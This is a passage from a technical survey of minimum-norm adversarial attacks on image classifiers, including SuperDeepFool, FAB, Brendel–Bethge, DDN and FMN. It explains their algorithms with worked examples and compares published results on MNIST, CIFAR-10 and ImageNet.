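| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.65 (46) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool improves greatly on DeepFool on every model, but its lead over the other attacks is narrow. On the MNIST model, ALMA and FMN found smaller median perturbations, although FMN failed on 11 per cent of the images. Part of the lead comes from SuperDeepFool's final line search, which shrinks the perturbation until it only just causes an error. Without it, SuperDeepFool's median on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 0.10, the same as ALMA's. On a CIFAR-10 model that Rony and colleagues had trained adversarially, ALMA's median was 0.71, while SuperDeepFool's was 0.73 even with the line search.

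DeepFool's figure of 0.26 is also uncertain. In their test of the line search, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report 0.19 for DeepFool on an ordinary WRN-28-10 network, and 0.16 with the search added. SuperDeepFool's norm is still roughly half the lower figure.

The gradient counts aren't all calculated the same way. On MNIST, FAB's 10,000 gradients for 1,000 steps amount to one per class per step. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, its 100 gradients can't include every class if it ran for at least 100 steps. A single DeepFool step over all ImageNet classes takes 999 gradients, but SuperDeepFool's total is 37, so that total must cover only a few classes or count all the gradients in a step as one.

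Run times avoid this problem. On the same hardware, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds on the ordinary WRN-28-10 network, and FMN, the next fastest attack timed, took 1.42 seconds. On an adversarially trained model, they took 2.93 and 10.25 seconds. This roughly threefold speedup is therefore better supported than the reduction in gradient computations, though SuperDeepFool's developers reported both.

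SuperDeepFool has a built-in stopping condition, so a user can't accept a slightly worse result to save computation. Stopping it early may leave no adversarial example.

### FAB: a weighted step within the pixel limits

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, had already tackled DeepFool's drift in a more gradual way. FAB selects the nearest estimated boundary as DeepFool does, then changes the step:

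1. Project the current image onto the estimated boundary, and project the original image onto it as well. Both projections respect the pixel limits.
2. Take a weighted average of the two results, giving the original image's projection a weight α.
3. Lengthen the move slightly to help it cross the boundary, by 5 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10.
4. If the classifier is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest error so far, then move 10 per cent of the way back to the original.
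5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
6. Search the line between the closest error and the original image for the boundary, using three more forward passes.

DeepFool projects the image onto the estimated boundary without accounting for the pixel limits, then clips it, which can pull it back off the boundary. Suppose the boundary requires two pixel changes to add up to 0.6, but the first pixel can rise by only 0.1. DeepFool's projection is (0.3, 0.3), which clipping turns into (0.1, 0.3), with a sum of 0.4. The smallest change that reaches the boundary within the limits is (0.1, 0.5). Computing it takes about as long as sorting the pixel values, so it adds little time to the network passes.

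The weight α is the current image's distance to the estimated boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and the original image's distance. Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linear estimate comes from the gradient at the current image, so it may be inaccurate near the original, and a small weight reduces the effect of that error. SuperDeepFool projects onto the same kind of estimate, without the pixel limits, but moves the full distance in one step.

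On the linear example, FAB's first step reaches 0.525u because both projections are 0.5u and the extrapolation adds 5 per cent. The classifier misclassifies this point, so the attack moves back to 0.4725u. The next step reaches about 0.503u. The final search interpolates between the margins at the two ends of the line. This is exact for a linear model, so the search finds the boundary at 0.5u.

Because FAB uses only ratios of margins to gradient norms, multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. In an L∞ test on a CIFAR-10 model, the result of PGD with cross-entropy did depend on the scale of the logits. PGD left the model with an accuracy of 90.2 per cent, but when the logits were divided by a million, it reduced accuracy to 12.9 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3 per cent without rescaling.

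For L2, Croce and Hein ran DeepFool from the Foolbox library and Carlini–Wagner from the CleverHans library, with up to 40 rounds of 10,000 steps. The table gives each attack's mean norm over the images on which it succeeded.

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
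| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

FAB's mean is within 5 per cent of Carlini–Wagner's on every model except the MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks. The gap there is larger than the means suggest, because Carlini–Wagner's mean of 1.76 leaves out its failures. With perturbations of norm up to 2, that model's accuracy was 64.4 per cent under Carlini–Wagner, 91.6 per cent under DeepFool and 0.2 per cent under FAB. This model also accounts for most of FAB's overall lead over Carlini–Wagner. Averaged over all six models and five perturbation sizes each, accuracy was 35.6 per cent under FAB and 45.1 per cent under Carlini–Wagner. Without that model, the figures are 39.6 and 40.9 per cent.

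FAB needed 100 starts to reach its best result on this model, an accuracy of 0.2 per cent at norm 2. A single start left accuracy at 15.6 per cent. Running 100 starts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 12,093 seconds, more than three times as long as Carlini–Wagner. Ten starts took a third of Carlini–Wagner's time and gave nearly the same average accuracy as 100.

FAB was slightly weaker than PGD on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. With ten starts each, FAB reduced average accuracy to 33.2 per cent and PGD reduced it to 31.8 per cent. PGD gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and perturbation size, but it needed a separate run for each size.

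### The Brendel–Bethge attack: walking along the boundary

DeepFool and FAB normally begin at the original image, where a robustly trained network may have misleading gradients. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) instead start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and follow the boundary towards the original. They argue that gradients are most reliable close to the boundary.

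The starting image can be random noise or the output of another attack. In their experiments it was the closest image in the data that the model gave a different label. The attack then runs a binary search of up to ten steps along the line from this image to the original, which finds a point on the boundary. From there, with current perturbation δ, it chooses each step s by solving

minimise ‖δ + s‖₂ subject to L(δ) + ∇L(δ)·s = 0, ‖s‖₂ ≤ r and 0 ≤ x + δ + s ≤ 1.

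The first constraint keeps the image on the linear estimate of the boundary. The second confines it to a trust region, the neighbourhood of radius r where the attack relies on that estimate.

Suppose the binary search in the linear example ends at 0.5u + 2v, which has norm 2.06, where v is a unit vector along the boundary. If r is 0.5, each step removes 0.5v, and after four steps the perturbation is 0.5u. With no limit on the step length, the attack would reach 0.5u in one step, because the solution would be the original image's projection onto the estimated boundary. FAB computes the same projection but gives it a weight of at most 0.1, and SuperDeepFool moves straight to it. On a curved boundary, the trust region stops the attack from stepping to a region where the estimate no longer holds.

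Brendel and colleagues used Foolbox for their comparison. They ran each attack five times on each of 1,000 images with a range of settings, up to 96 for Carlini–Wagner. The table gives median L2 norms for untargeted attacks.

| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable L∞ defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
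| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Like FAB, the Brendel–Bethge attack makes its largest gains on MNIST models built to resist L∞ attacks. The model in the first row is from Mądry and colleagues, whose L∞-trained MNIST model Croce and Hein also used. FAB's mean of 1.12 is close to Brendel–Bethge's median of 1.15, and both attacks found weaknesses that a long Carlini–Wagner search missed. On most of the other models, Carlini–Wagner or DDN was nearly as good.

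The Brendel–Bethge attack usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred steps. These figures use the best setting for each budget, chosen afterwards, so a single untuned run would do worse. Brendel–Bethge is fairly tolerant of a bad setting. Changing its trust region's radius by a factor of 100 worsened the result by less than 15 per cent, whereas a tenfold error in Carlini–Wagner's settings worsened it by almost 50 per cent. Repeated runs matter more, and using one run and one setting instead of the full search worsened the result by 15 to 19 per cent.

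The ranking of rival attacks can change from one paper to the next. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues found a median perturbation of 0.14 with Carlini–Wagner and 0.24 with DDN, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found 0.21 with Carlini–Wagner and 0.17 with DDN. The two papers tuned the attacks differently and may have used networks with different weights. Cinà and colleagues warn that differences in models, code and budgets have led papers to overestimate some attacks and underestimate others. The small leads in these tables are therefore weak evidence for ranking the attacks, but the gaps on the L∞-trained MNIST model are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

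### Cost per step and the number of classes

DeepFool and FAB need the gradient of every margin to find the nearest estimated boundary. Croce and Hein count a FAB step as two forward passes and one backward pass, but that backward pass computes the gradients for all classes. They acknowledge that its time and memory grow with the number of classes. The table counts each class's gradient as a separate backward pass.

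| Attack | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Total with 10 classes | Total with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, all classes | 1 | one per other class | 10 | 1,000 |
| FAB, all classes | 2 | one per other class | 11 | 1,001 |
| FAB, one target class | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each inner step of SuperDeepFool requires the same computation as a DeepFool step, and the projection adds one backward pass per round. Brendel–Bethge needs only the margin against the highest-scoring other class, so the number of passes doesn't increase with the number of classes. It must also solve the trust-region problem at each step, but Brendel and colleagues wrote their own solver and report little effect on run time. The binary search adds up to ten forward passes per image.

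At 1,000 passes per step, three DeepFool steps on ImageNet would take 3,000 passes, more than a 1,000-step run of PGD. Implementations avoid this by considering fewer classes, at the risk of leaving out the nearest one. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test as one of DeepFool's settings.

FAB's targeted version aims at one high-scoring class per run but accepts any misclassification it finds. Croce and Hein report that, with the ten highest-scoring classes as targets, it almost always beat the full version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always did worse on MNIST.

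## Separating the direction of the perturbation from its norm

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, stores the norm of the perturbation as a separate number, ε, and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Carlini–Wagner instead controls the norm through a penalty weight, and DeepFool calculates it from a linear estimate of the boundary. At each step, DDN increases ε by 5 per cent if the classifier's prediction is still right and reduces ε by 5 per cent if the prediction is wrong. A step takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of classes, and 100 steps are usually enough.

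### The algorithm

DDN starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1, then repeats these steps K times:

1. Run a forward pass on x + δ and note whether the classifier is wrong. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class.
2. Scale the gradient to length α and add it to δ, which raises the loss.
3. Multiply ε by 1 + γ if the classifier was right in the first step, or by 1 − γ if it was wrong.
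4. Rescale δ so that its norm is exactly ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, then round every value to one of 256 levels.

The attack returns the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation norm from the whole run. It can't return the last image by default, because changes in ε keep moving the image across the decision boundary and the last one may be correctly classified. In a targeted attack, the second step subtracts the gradient of the target class's loss, and the third step checks whether the classifier outputs the target class.

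Carlini and Wagner had called cross-entropy the worst of the losses they compared, and DDN uses it anyway. With pₖ for the probability of class k and Lₖ for the logit of the true class minus the logit of k, the gradient of the loss is

∇(−log p of the true class) = −Σ pₖ∇Lₖ, summed over the wrong classes.

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and only its length depends on the probability. Scaling the gradient to length α therefore keeps the step from shrinking far from the boundary, where the loss is almost flat. With more classes, the gradient is a weighted mixture of the directions that lower the margin against each wrong class. Two wrong classes whose logits differ by 1 have weights in the ratio 2.7 to 1, so an early step can point between their two directions.

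Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, which can let it dominate the norm in a penalty attack. Rony and colleagues point out that this is harmless in DDN, because ε changes according to the predicted label, not the loss. However, scaling can't recover a gradient that 32-bit arithmetic has rounded to zero, as happened to L-BFGS on distilled networks.

The step length α starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 along half a cosine wave:

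α = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 + cos(πk/K))/2,

where k counts the steps from zero. When δ has norm 1, a step of length 1 at right angles to it turns the direction by 45 degrees, while a step of length 0.01 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. Early steps can therefore change the direction completely, and late ones only refine it.

Unlike the projection in PGD, the rescaling also lengthens perturbations that are too short, so δ always lies on the sphere of radius ε before clipping. Clipping can then shorten it. For example, if ε is 1, the direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the second pixel is already black, clipping leaves (0.6, 0), which has a norm of 0.6. If this perturbation isn't adversarial, ε keeps growing until the clipped perturbation is large enough to be. DDN compares results by their norm after clipping, so the gap between that norm and ε doesn't affect the comparison.

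The DDN paper describes the update in two slightly different ways, so anyone implementing it has to choose one. The pseudocode adds each step to the perturbation as it was before rescaling, whereas the text and diagram add it to the perturbation after rescaling and clipping. The worked examples below follow the text.

### Why γ is 0.05

Rony and colleagues derive γ from the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows, which is one value moving by one level. Its norm is 1/255. Because DDN rounds, a change of just under 1.5/255 to a single value also ends up as 1/255. The attack must therefore be able to shrink ε from 1 to below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059, within K steps:

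(1 − γ)ᴷ < 0.0059, so γ > 1 − 0.0059^(1/K).

For K = 100 the bound is 0.0501, which they round to 0.05, strictly a slightly too small value. The first step always raises ε if the classifier labels the original image correctly, so reaching 0.0059 takes 103 steps. This has no practical effect in their experiments, where the distances are typically at least 20 times larger than 0.0059.

The same formula gives γ = 0.017 for 300 steps and 0.005 for 1,000, but Rony and colleagues kept γ at 0.05 for every budget. With a smaller γ, ε would take longer to reach the boundary but would then stay closer to it. The later FMN attack reduces γ during the run so that ε reaches the boundary quickly and then stays close to it.

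### The linear example

In the linear example, the margin is 2(0.5 − u·δ) and the minimum norm is 0.5. Every gradient points along u, so the direction is correct from the first step and only ε has to change. The table shows how ε changes with γ = 0.05, ignoring rounding and the pixel limits.

| Step | ε after the step | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.998 | wrong |
| 15 | 0.512 | wrong |
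| 16 | 0.486 | right |
| 17 | 0.511 | wrong |
| 33 | 0.5007 | wrong |
| 34 | 0.476 | right |
| 35 | 0.4994 | right |
| 36 | 0.524 | wrong |
| 74 | 0.50002 | wrong |

From step 15 on, ε alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease and one increase together multiply it by

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975.

The norms of the successful perturbations therefore fall by a quarter of a per cent every two steps, although each step changes ε by 5 per cent. At step 33 the norm is 0.5007, within 0.15 per cent of the minimum. The next increase leaves ε just short of the boundary, so DDN raises it again and begins a new descent from 0.524, which ends at 0.50002. A descent from 5 per cent above the boundary takes about 39 steps, so a 100-step run has room for two.

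In the same example, the penalty attack was about as quick with C at 50, but with C at 0.6 it took 89 steps just to cross the boundary. DDN has no such weight to choose. Making the margin ten times as steep would cut the threshold for C to a tenth but leave the DDN run unchanged, because the label and the gradient's direction would stay the same.

### A curved boundary

On the curved boundary from the previous section, with margin 1 − a − ab, the direction has to change as well. The nearest point is (0.724, 0.380), at a distance of 0.818 and an angle of 27.7 degrees to the first axis. The table shows the first six steps of a 100-step DDN run.

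| Step | Perturbation | Norm | Angle | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.050, 0) | 1.050 | 0° | −0.05 |
| 2 | (0.921, 0.383) | 0.998 | 22.6° | −0.27 |
| 3 | (0.836, 0.447) | 0.948 | 28.1° | −0.21 |
| 4 | (0.787, 0.438) | 0.900 | 29.1° | −0.13 |
| 5 | (0.749, 0.413) | 0.855 | 28.9° | −0.06 |
| 6 | (0.715, 0.386) | 0.812 | 28.4° | +0.01 |

DDN's first step leads to the same point as DeepFool's. The gradient there has a component along the second axis, so the second step turns the perturbation most of the way towards the nearest point. DDN keeps turning the perturbation after finding an error, whereas DeepFool stops. At step 6 the norm is below 0.818, which is too small for a perturbation in any direction to cause an error, and ε begins to alternate as in the linear example. By step 39 the attack has found an error at a norm of 0.820, within 0.2 per cent of the minimum.

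δ stops turning when the gradient is parallel to it, because adding the gradient then changes only δ's length, and the rescaling cancels that change. SuperDeepFool enforces this same parallel-to-normal condition by projection, whereas DDN approaches it gradually without a separate projection step. In both methods, the condition can hold at a point that isn't the nearest one. On the boundary 1 − a − b², where SuperDeepFool failed to find the nearest point, DDN's gradient also stays on the first axis, and the norm of the perturbation it finds never falls below 1.

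### Where the speed comes from

A single run of DDN replaces the nine separate runs of the search over C. Like C, ε controls how hard the attack pushes towards an error, but DDN adapts ε to each image while it is still improving the direction of the perturbation.

DDN's steps also have a known length, whatever the size of the gradient. This is a large advantage over plain gradient descent on cross-entropy but a smaller one over Carlini–Wagner, which uses the logit margin, whose slope is steadier, and Adam, which already adjusts for the size of the gradient.

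The yes-or-no test makes the norm change at a fixed rate, whereas in a penalty attack the rate depends on the learning rate, C and the slope of the margin. In the linear example, the penalty attack could shrink an oversized perturbation by only 2 per cent per step. DDN shrinks it by 5 per cent, and the test needs no extra pass because the forward pass that precedes the gradient already gives the label. If the classifier is right only because the direction is still poor, DDN raises ε by 5 per cent and can undo this at the next step, but a search over C that makes the same mistake permanently rules out part of its interval.

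Rony and colleagues didn't test any of these features in isolation. Their closest experiment is a single Carlini–Wagner run of 100 steps with one tuned C for each data set, which removes only the outer search. DDN with 100 steps had a lower median norm on all three data sets: 1.45 against 1.64 on MNIST, 0.133 against 0.162 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.96 on ImageNet. Removing the search is therefore not enough to match DDN. But the run used the same C for every image in a data set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scaled steps from the effect of a norm that adapts to the image.

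### The starting norm

Because ε changes by a fixed percentage at each step, a bad starting value can take many steps to correct. With γ = 0.05, ε needs about 47 steps to grow tenfold and about 45 to shrink to a tenth. Starting from 1, DDN reaches the median distance in 8 steps on Rony and colleagues' MNIST network, about 25 on their ImageNet network and about 40 on their CIFAR-10 network. A starting value of 1 is therefore a reasonable compromise for these networks with a budget of 100 steps. Foolbox defaults to this value, with 100 steps and γ = 0.05.

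SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn* instead gives a default initial norm of 8/255, or about 0.031. With a constant γ of 0.05, ε would take 79 steps to reach the MNIST median of 1.45, leaving 21 of the 100 steps. This initial norm would suit the ordinary CIFAR-10 network better than 1 does, since ε would reach that network's median distance in 30 steps.

When the scale of the distances is unknown, it is safer to start ε too high than too low. If ε starts too high, the attack usually finds a misclassification at once, and the steps it spends shrinking ε also improve the direction. If ε starts too low, the attack has nothing to return until ε has grown enough. After 40 steps from 8/255, ε can be no larger than 0.22, so a short run would fail on any image whose smallest adversarial perturbation is longer than that.

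### Untargeted results

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the full Carlini–Wagner search and with DeepFool. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with accuracies of 99.4 and 85.5 per cent, and 1,000 random ImageNet validation images that Inception v3 classified correctly. DDN used the same ε, γ and α schedule throughout. Carlini–Wagner used its published settings, and DeepFool, from the Foolbox library, ran for at most 100 iterations. The mean norm includes only successful attacks, while the median counts each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image.

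| Data set and attack | Success (%) | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Seconds for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 75.4 | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | not reported |
| MNIST, DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
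| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99.7 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 98.5 | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | not reported |
| ImageNet, DDN, 100 steps | 99.6 | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

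With 100 steps, DDN was between 200 and 600 times faster than Carlini–Wagner. Both attacks took about 6 seconds per gradient for the 1,000 ImageNet images, so DDN was faster because it computed fewer gradients, not because its code was faster. The comparison omits run times for DeepFool because the Foolbox version attacked one image at a time on the CPU instead of the GPU.

Carlini–Wagner stayed slightly better on MNIST, where DDN's mean norm was 4 per cent higher after 100 steps and 2 per cent higher after 1,000. On ImageNet, DDN's mean after 100 steps was 18 per cent lower than Carlini–Wagner's. This may be because nobody tuned the full Carlini–Wagner search for this network. The four images on which DDN failed don't explain the difference, since with 300 steps it succeeded on every image and its mean fell further, to 0.375. The later papers that tested both attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50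 disagree about which is better.

DeepFool had the lowest median norm on ImageNet, 18 per cent below DDN's after 100 steps, and needed only 41 gradients. Its mean was about the same as DDN's, so it must have done much worse than DDN on some images. It failed on 15 of the 1,000 ImageNet images and a quarter of the MNIST images.

Increasing the number of DDN steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered the median perturbation norm by only about 1 per cent on every data set. The mean on ImageNet fell by 6 per cent, so the extra steps mattered mostly for a minority of difficult images.

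The order changes again on robust models. Rony and colleagues also attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, WRN-28-10, and four adversarially trained models. Two of the four came from Mądry and colleagues, and Rony and colleagues trained the other two on DDN examples. The table gives median L2 norms.

| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.127 | 0.424 | 0.137 |
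| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 0.605 | 0.958 | 0.588 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.825 | 1.116 | 0.818 |
| MNIST, Mądry | 2.11 | 5.29 | 1.90 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.61 | 4.18 | 2.58 |

On the ordinary WRN-28-10, Carlini–Wagner's median perturbation norm was 7 per cent lower than DDN's, although DDN had done better on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. DDN did better on all four robust models, but its lead was clear only on the Mądry MNIST model. Even there, it found no adversarial example for 0.4 per cent of the images, and its median was far above the 1.15 that the Brendel–Bethge attack later reached. DeepFool was much worse than both on every robust model, so its good median on an ordinary ImageNet network is little evidence of its value for testing defences.

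### Targeted results

For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 random classes for each ImageNet image. The table shows the mean norm over all targets and over the hardest target for each image.

| Data set | Carlini–Wagner, all targets | DDN 100, all targets | DDN 1,000, all targets | Carlini–Wagner, hardest | DDN 100, hardest | DDN 1,000, hardest |
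|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.948 | 1.976 | 1.951 | 2.537 | 2.601 | 2.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 1.026 | 0.844 | 2.22 | 1.707 | 1.224 |

On MNIST, DDN came within 2 per cent of Carlini–Wagner over all targets after 100 steps and matched it after 1,000. On CIFAR-10 it was still 2 to 4 per cent behind after 1,000 steps. On ImageNet its perturbations for the hardest class were 23 per cent smaller than Carlini–Wagner's after 100 steps and 45 per cent smaller after 1,000. Over all ImageNet targets, DDN was 7 per cent worse than the full Carlini–Wagner search after 100 steps and better after 300, at 0.902, although Rony and colleagues write that it beats Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet with 100 steps.

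The ImageNet comparison is also less direct than the others. Its Carlini–Wagner figures come from Carlini and Wagner's own paper, so the two attacks were tested on different random images. Time is an obstacle to rerunning their attack. At the untargeted rate of 128 seconds per attack, 100,000 targeted attacks would take almost five months on the same graphics card, while the same number of 100-step DDN attacks would take about 16 hours.

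On ImageNet, as on MNIST, a short Carlini–Wagner run often missed difficult targets. With at most 100 steps, it reached the hardest class for 81 per cent of the images with the steps split into four rounds and 66 per cent with a single round. DDN reached that class for 99.5 per cent.

DDN also did well outside its developers' own tests. Rony and colleagues used it in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers didn't have access to the model's weights, and placed first in untargeted attacks and third in targeted attacks.

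### Rounding to 256 levels

Image files normally store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so an attack that uses finer values may find a perturbation that an ordinary file can't store. Rounding the perturbed image afterwards can make the classifier label it correctly again. DDN rounds the image in each iteration, so it always tests the label on an image that a file could store.

The effect depends on how large the perturbation is relative to one level. DDN's median norm with 100 steps corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 13 levels per value on MNIST, 0.6 of a level on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on ImageNet. For ImageNet, the calculation is

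0.32 ÷ √(299 × 299 × 3) × 255 ≈ 0.16,

or about a sixth of a grey level. If the perturbation were spread evenly, every change would be less than half a level, and rounding would erase all of it. A rounded perturbation of this size must therefore be concentrated in few values. Each value that changes at all contributes at least (1/255)² to the squared norm, so at most (0.32 × 255)² ≈ 6,700 of the 268,000 values can change, or 2.5 per cent of them.

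The ImageNet comparison is harder on DDN than it looks, because Rony and colleagues mention rounding only for DDN's results. DeepFool's median of 0.266 equals an average change of 0.13 of a level, so much of that perturbation might disappear in an 8-bit file. They didn't run DDN without rounding, so we don't know how much rounding hurt its results. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found the opposite order on an ordinary ResNet-50, though the different network could also explain that.

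Rounding could also weaken the last steps of a DDN run. A step of length 0.01, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each value by 0.005 of a level. Unless the gradient is highly concentrated, rounding immediately undoes such a step. An attacker who only wants to measure a model's robustness to real-valued inputs can switch rounding off, but distances from rounded and unrounded attacks are not strictly comparable on large images.

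### Training on DDN examples

Adversarial training with an attack that needs 100 gradients is still slow, but it is now feasible. Rony and colleagues ran DDN for 100 steps on every training image, shortened any perturbation above a maximum norm of 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10, and trained the network on the perturbed images alone. For CIFAR-10, they saved time by first training on clean images for 200 epochs and then using DDN examples for only the last 30.

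PGD training searches for the highest loss anywhere in the ball, so its perturbations tend to use the whole permitted norm, while DDN training searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If an image lies 0.3 from the boundary, the network trains on a perturbation of about 0.3 even though the limit is 1. Rony and colleagues intended this to push the boundary away from each image, but they acknowledge that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training.

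They measured accuracy against the smallest perturbation that Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or DDN found. At norm 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their model was 67.6 per cent accurate, compared with 56.1 per cent for the Mądry model and 0.1 per cent for an ordinary network. At norm 1.5 on MNIST, their model was 87.2 per cent accurate and the Mądry model 67.3 per cent. Some perturbations that fooled their MNIST model had changed the digit itself, for instance making a 0 look like a 6, so at large norms a prediction counted as an error may be reasonable.

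Mądry and colleagues trained their models to resist L∞ perturbations, while Rony and colleagues trained and tested theirs with L2 perturbations. The 11.5-point gap on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the choice of norm as much as from the use of DDN.

A fairer comparison is with other models built for L2. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks public models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. That attack is usually AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At norm 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues' model scores 66.4 per cent, about a point below their own measurement. Two other models from 2019 and 2020 score 69.2 and 67.7 per cent, the second with a smaller network. Training on DDN examples thus had no lasting advantage over other L2 defences of its time. In 2020, RobustBench listed the Mądry model in its L∞ ranking but not its L2 one.

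L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 has since risen by almost 20 percentage points. As of May 2026, the model trained on DDN examples ranks 19th of 20 robust models. The leader, at 85.0 per cent, comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which added images from a generative model to the training data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks MeanSparse, a 2024 model, first at 87.3 per cent because he counts only AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues list it at 84.3 per cent in RobustBench. In the L∞ ranking, they attribute a similar reduction for MeanSparse to a version of APGD that approximates the gradient of the defence's added component, and the same kind of attack probably explains the lower L2 figure. As Bunzel notes, the newest model in the rankings dates from 2024, so the rankings may not include the strongest current defences.

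## Adapting the norm constraint during the search

DDN changes ε by 5 per cent at every step, however far the image is from the decision boundary. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the logit margin to estimate a suitable ε, then adjusts it in smaller and smaller steps. FMN also works with the L0, L1 and L∞ norms, to which DDN is poorly suited. In L2, the two attacks find perturbations of similar size.

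### The FMN algorithm

FMN starts with δ = 0 and ε = 0. Each of its K steps runs one forward and one backward pass to get the margin L and its gradient ∇L at the current image, then updates first ε and then δ.

The update of ε, called the ε-step, follows one of three rules:

- If the classifier is right and the attack has not yet found an error, ε = ‖δ‖₂ + L/‖∇L‖₂.
- If the classifier is right but the attack found an error earlier, ε grows to ε(1 + γ).
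- If the classifier is wrong, the attack saves δ as δ* if it is the smallest successful perturbation so far, then sets ε to the smaller of ε(1 − γ) and ‖δ*‖₂.

The δ-step updates δ with one step of PGD on the logit margin L. It replaces δ with δ − α∇L/‖∇L‖₂, projects the result onto the L2 ball whose radius is the current ε, and clips the image to the pixel limits.

After the last step, the attack returns δ*. Both γ and α shrink along half a cosine wave. For γ the schedule is

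γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the number of the step, γ₀ the initial value and γ_K the final one. Pintor and colleagues used a γ₀ of 0.05 or 0.3 and a γ_K of 0.0001. With γ₀ at 0.05, ε changes by 2.5 per cent per step halfway through the run and by about 0.13 per cent when a tenth of the steps remain.

The first rule for ε adds DeepFool's distance estimate, L/‖∇L‖₂, to the current norm. In a linear model, the resulting radius always reaches the boundary, because the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. The radius is larger than necessary when the shortest path from the current point to the boundary doesn't lead directly away from the original image.

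A nearly flat gradient can make the estimate far too large, but the third rule limits the effect. For example, if the estimate is 20 and α is 1, δ can still grow by at most 1 per step. An error that the attack finds after three steps therefore has a norm of at most 3, and so does the next ε. If DDN started with ε = 20, it would scale the perturbation to that norm at once and then need dozens of steps to shrink it.

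### A tie at the decision boundary

In the linear example, with margin 2(0.5 − u·δ), the first ε is already correct:

ε = 0 + 1/2 = 0.5.

When α is near 1, the δ-step moves the perturbation to about u, and the projection brings it back to 0.5u, the exact minimum. DDN took 33 steps to come within 0.15 per cent of that minimum.

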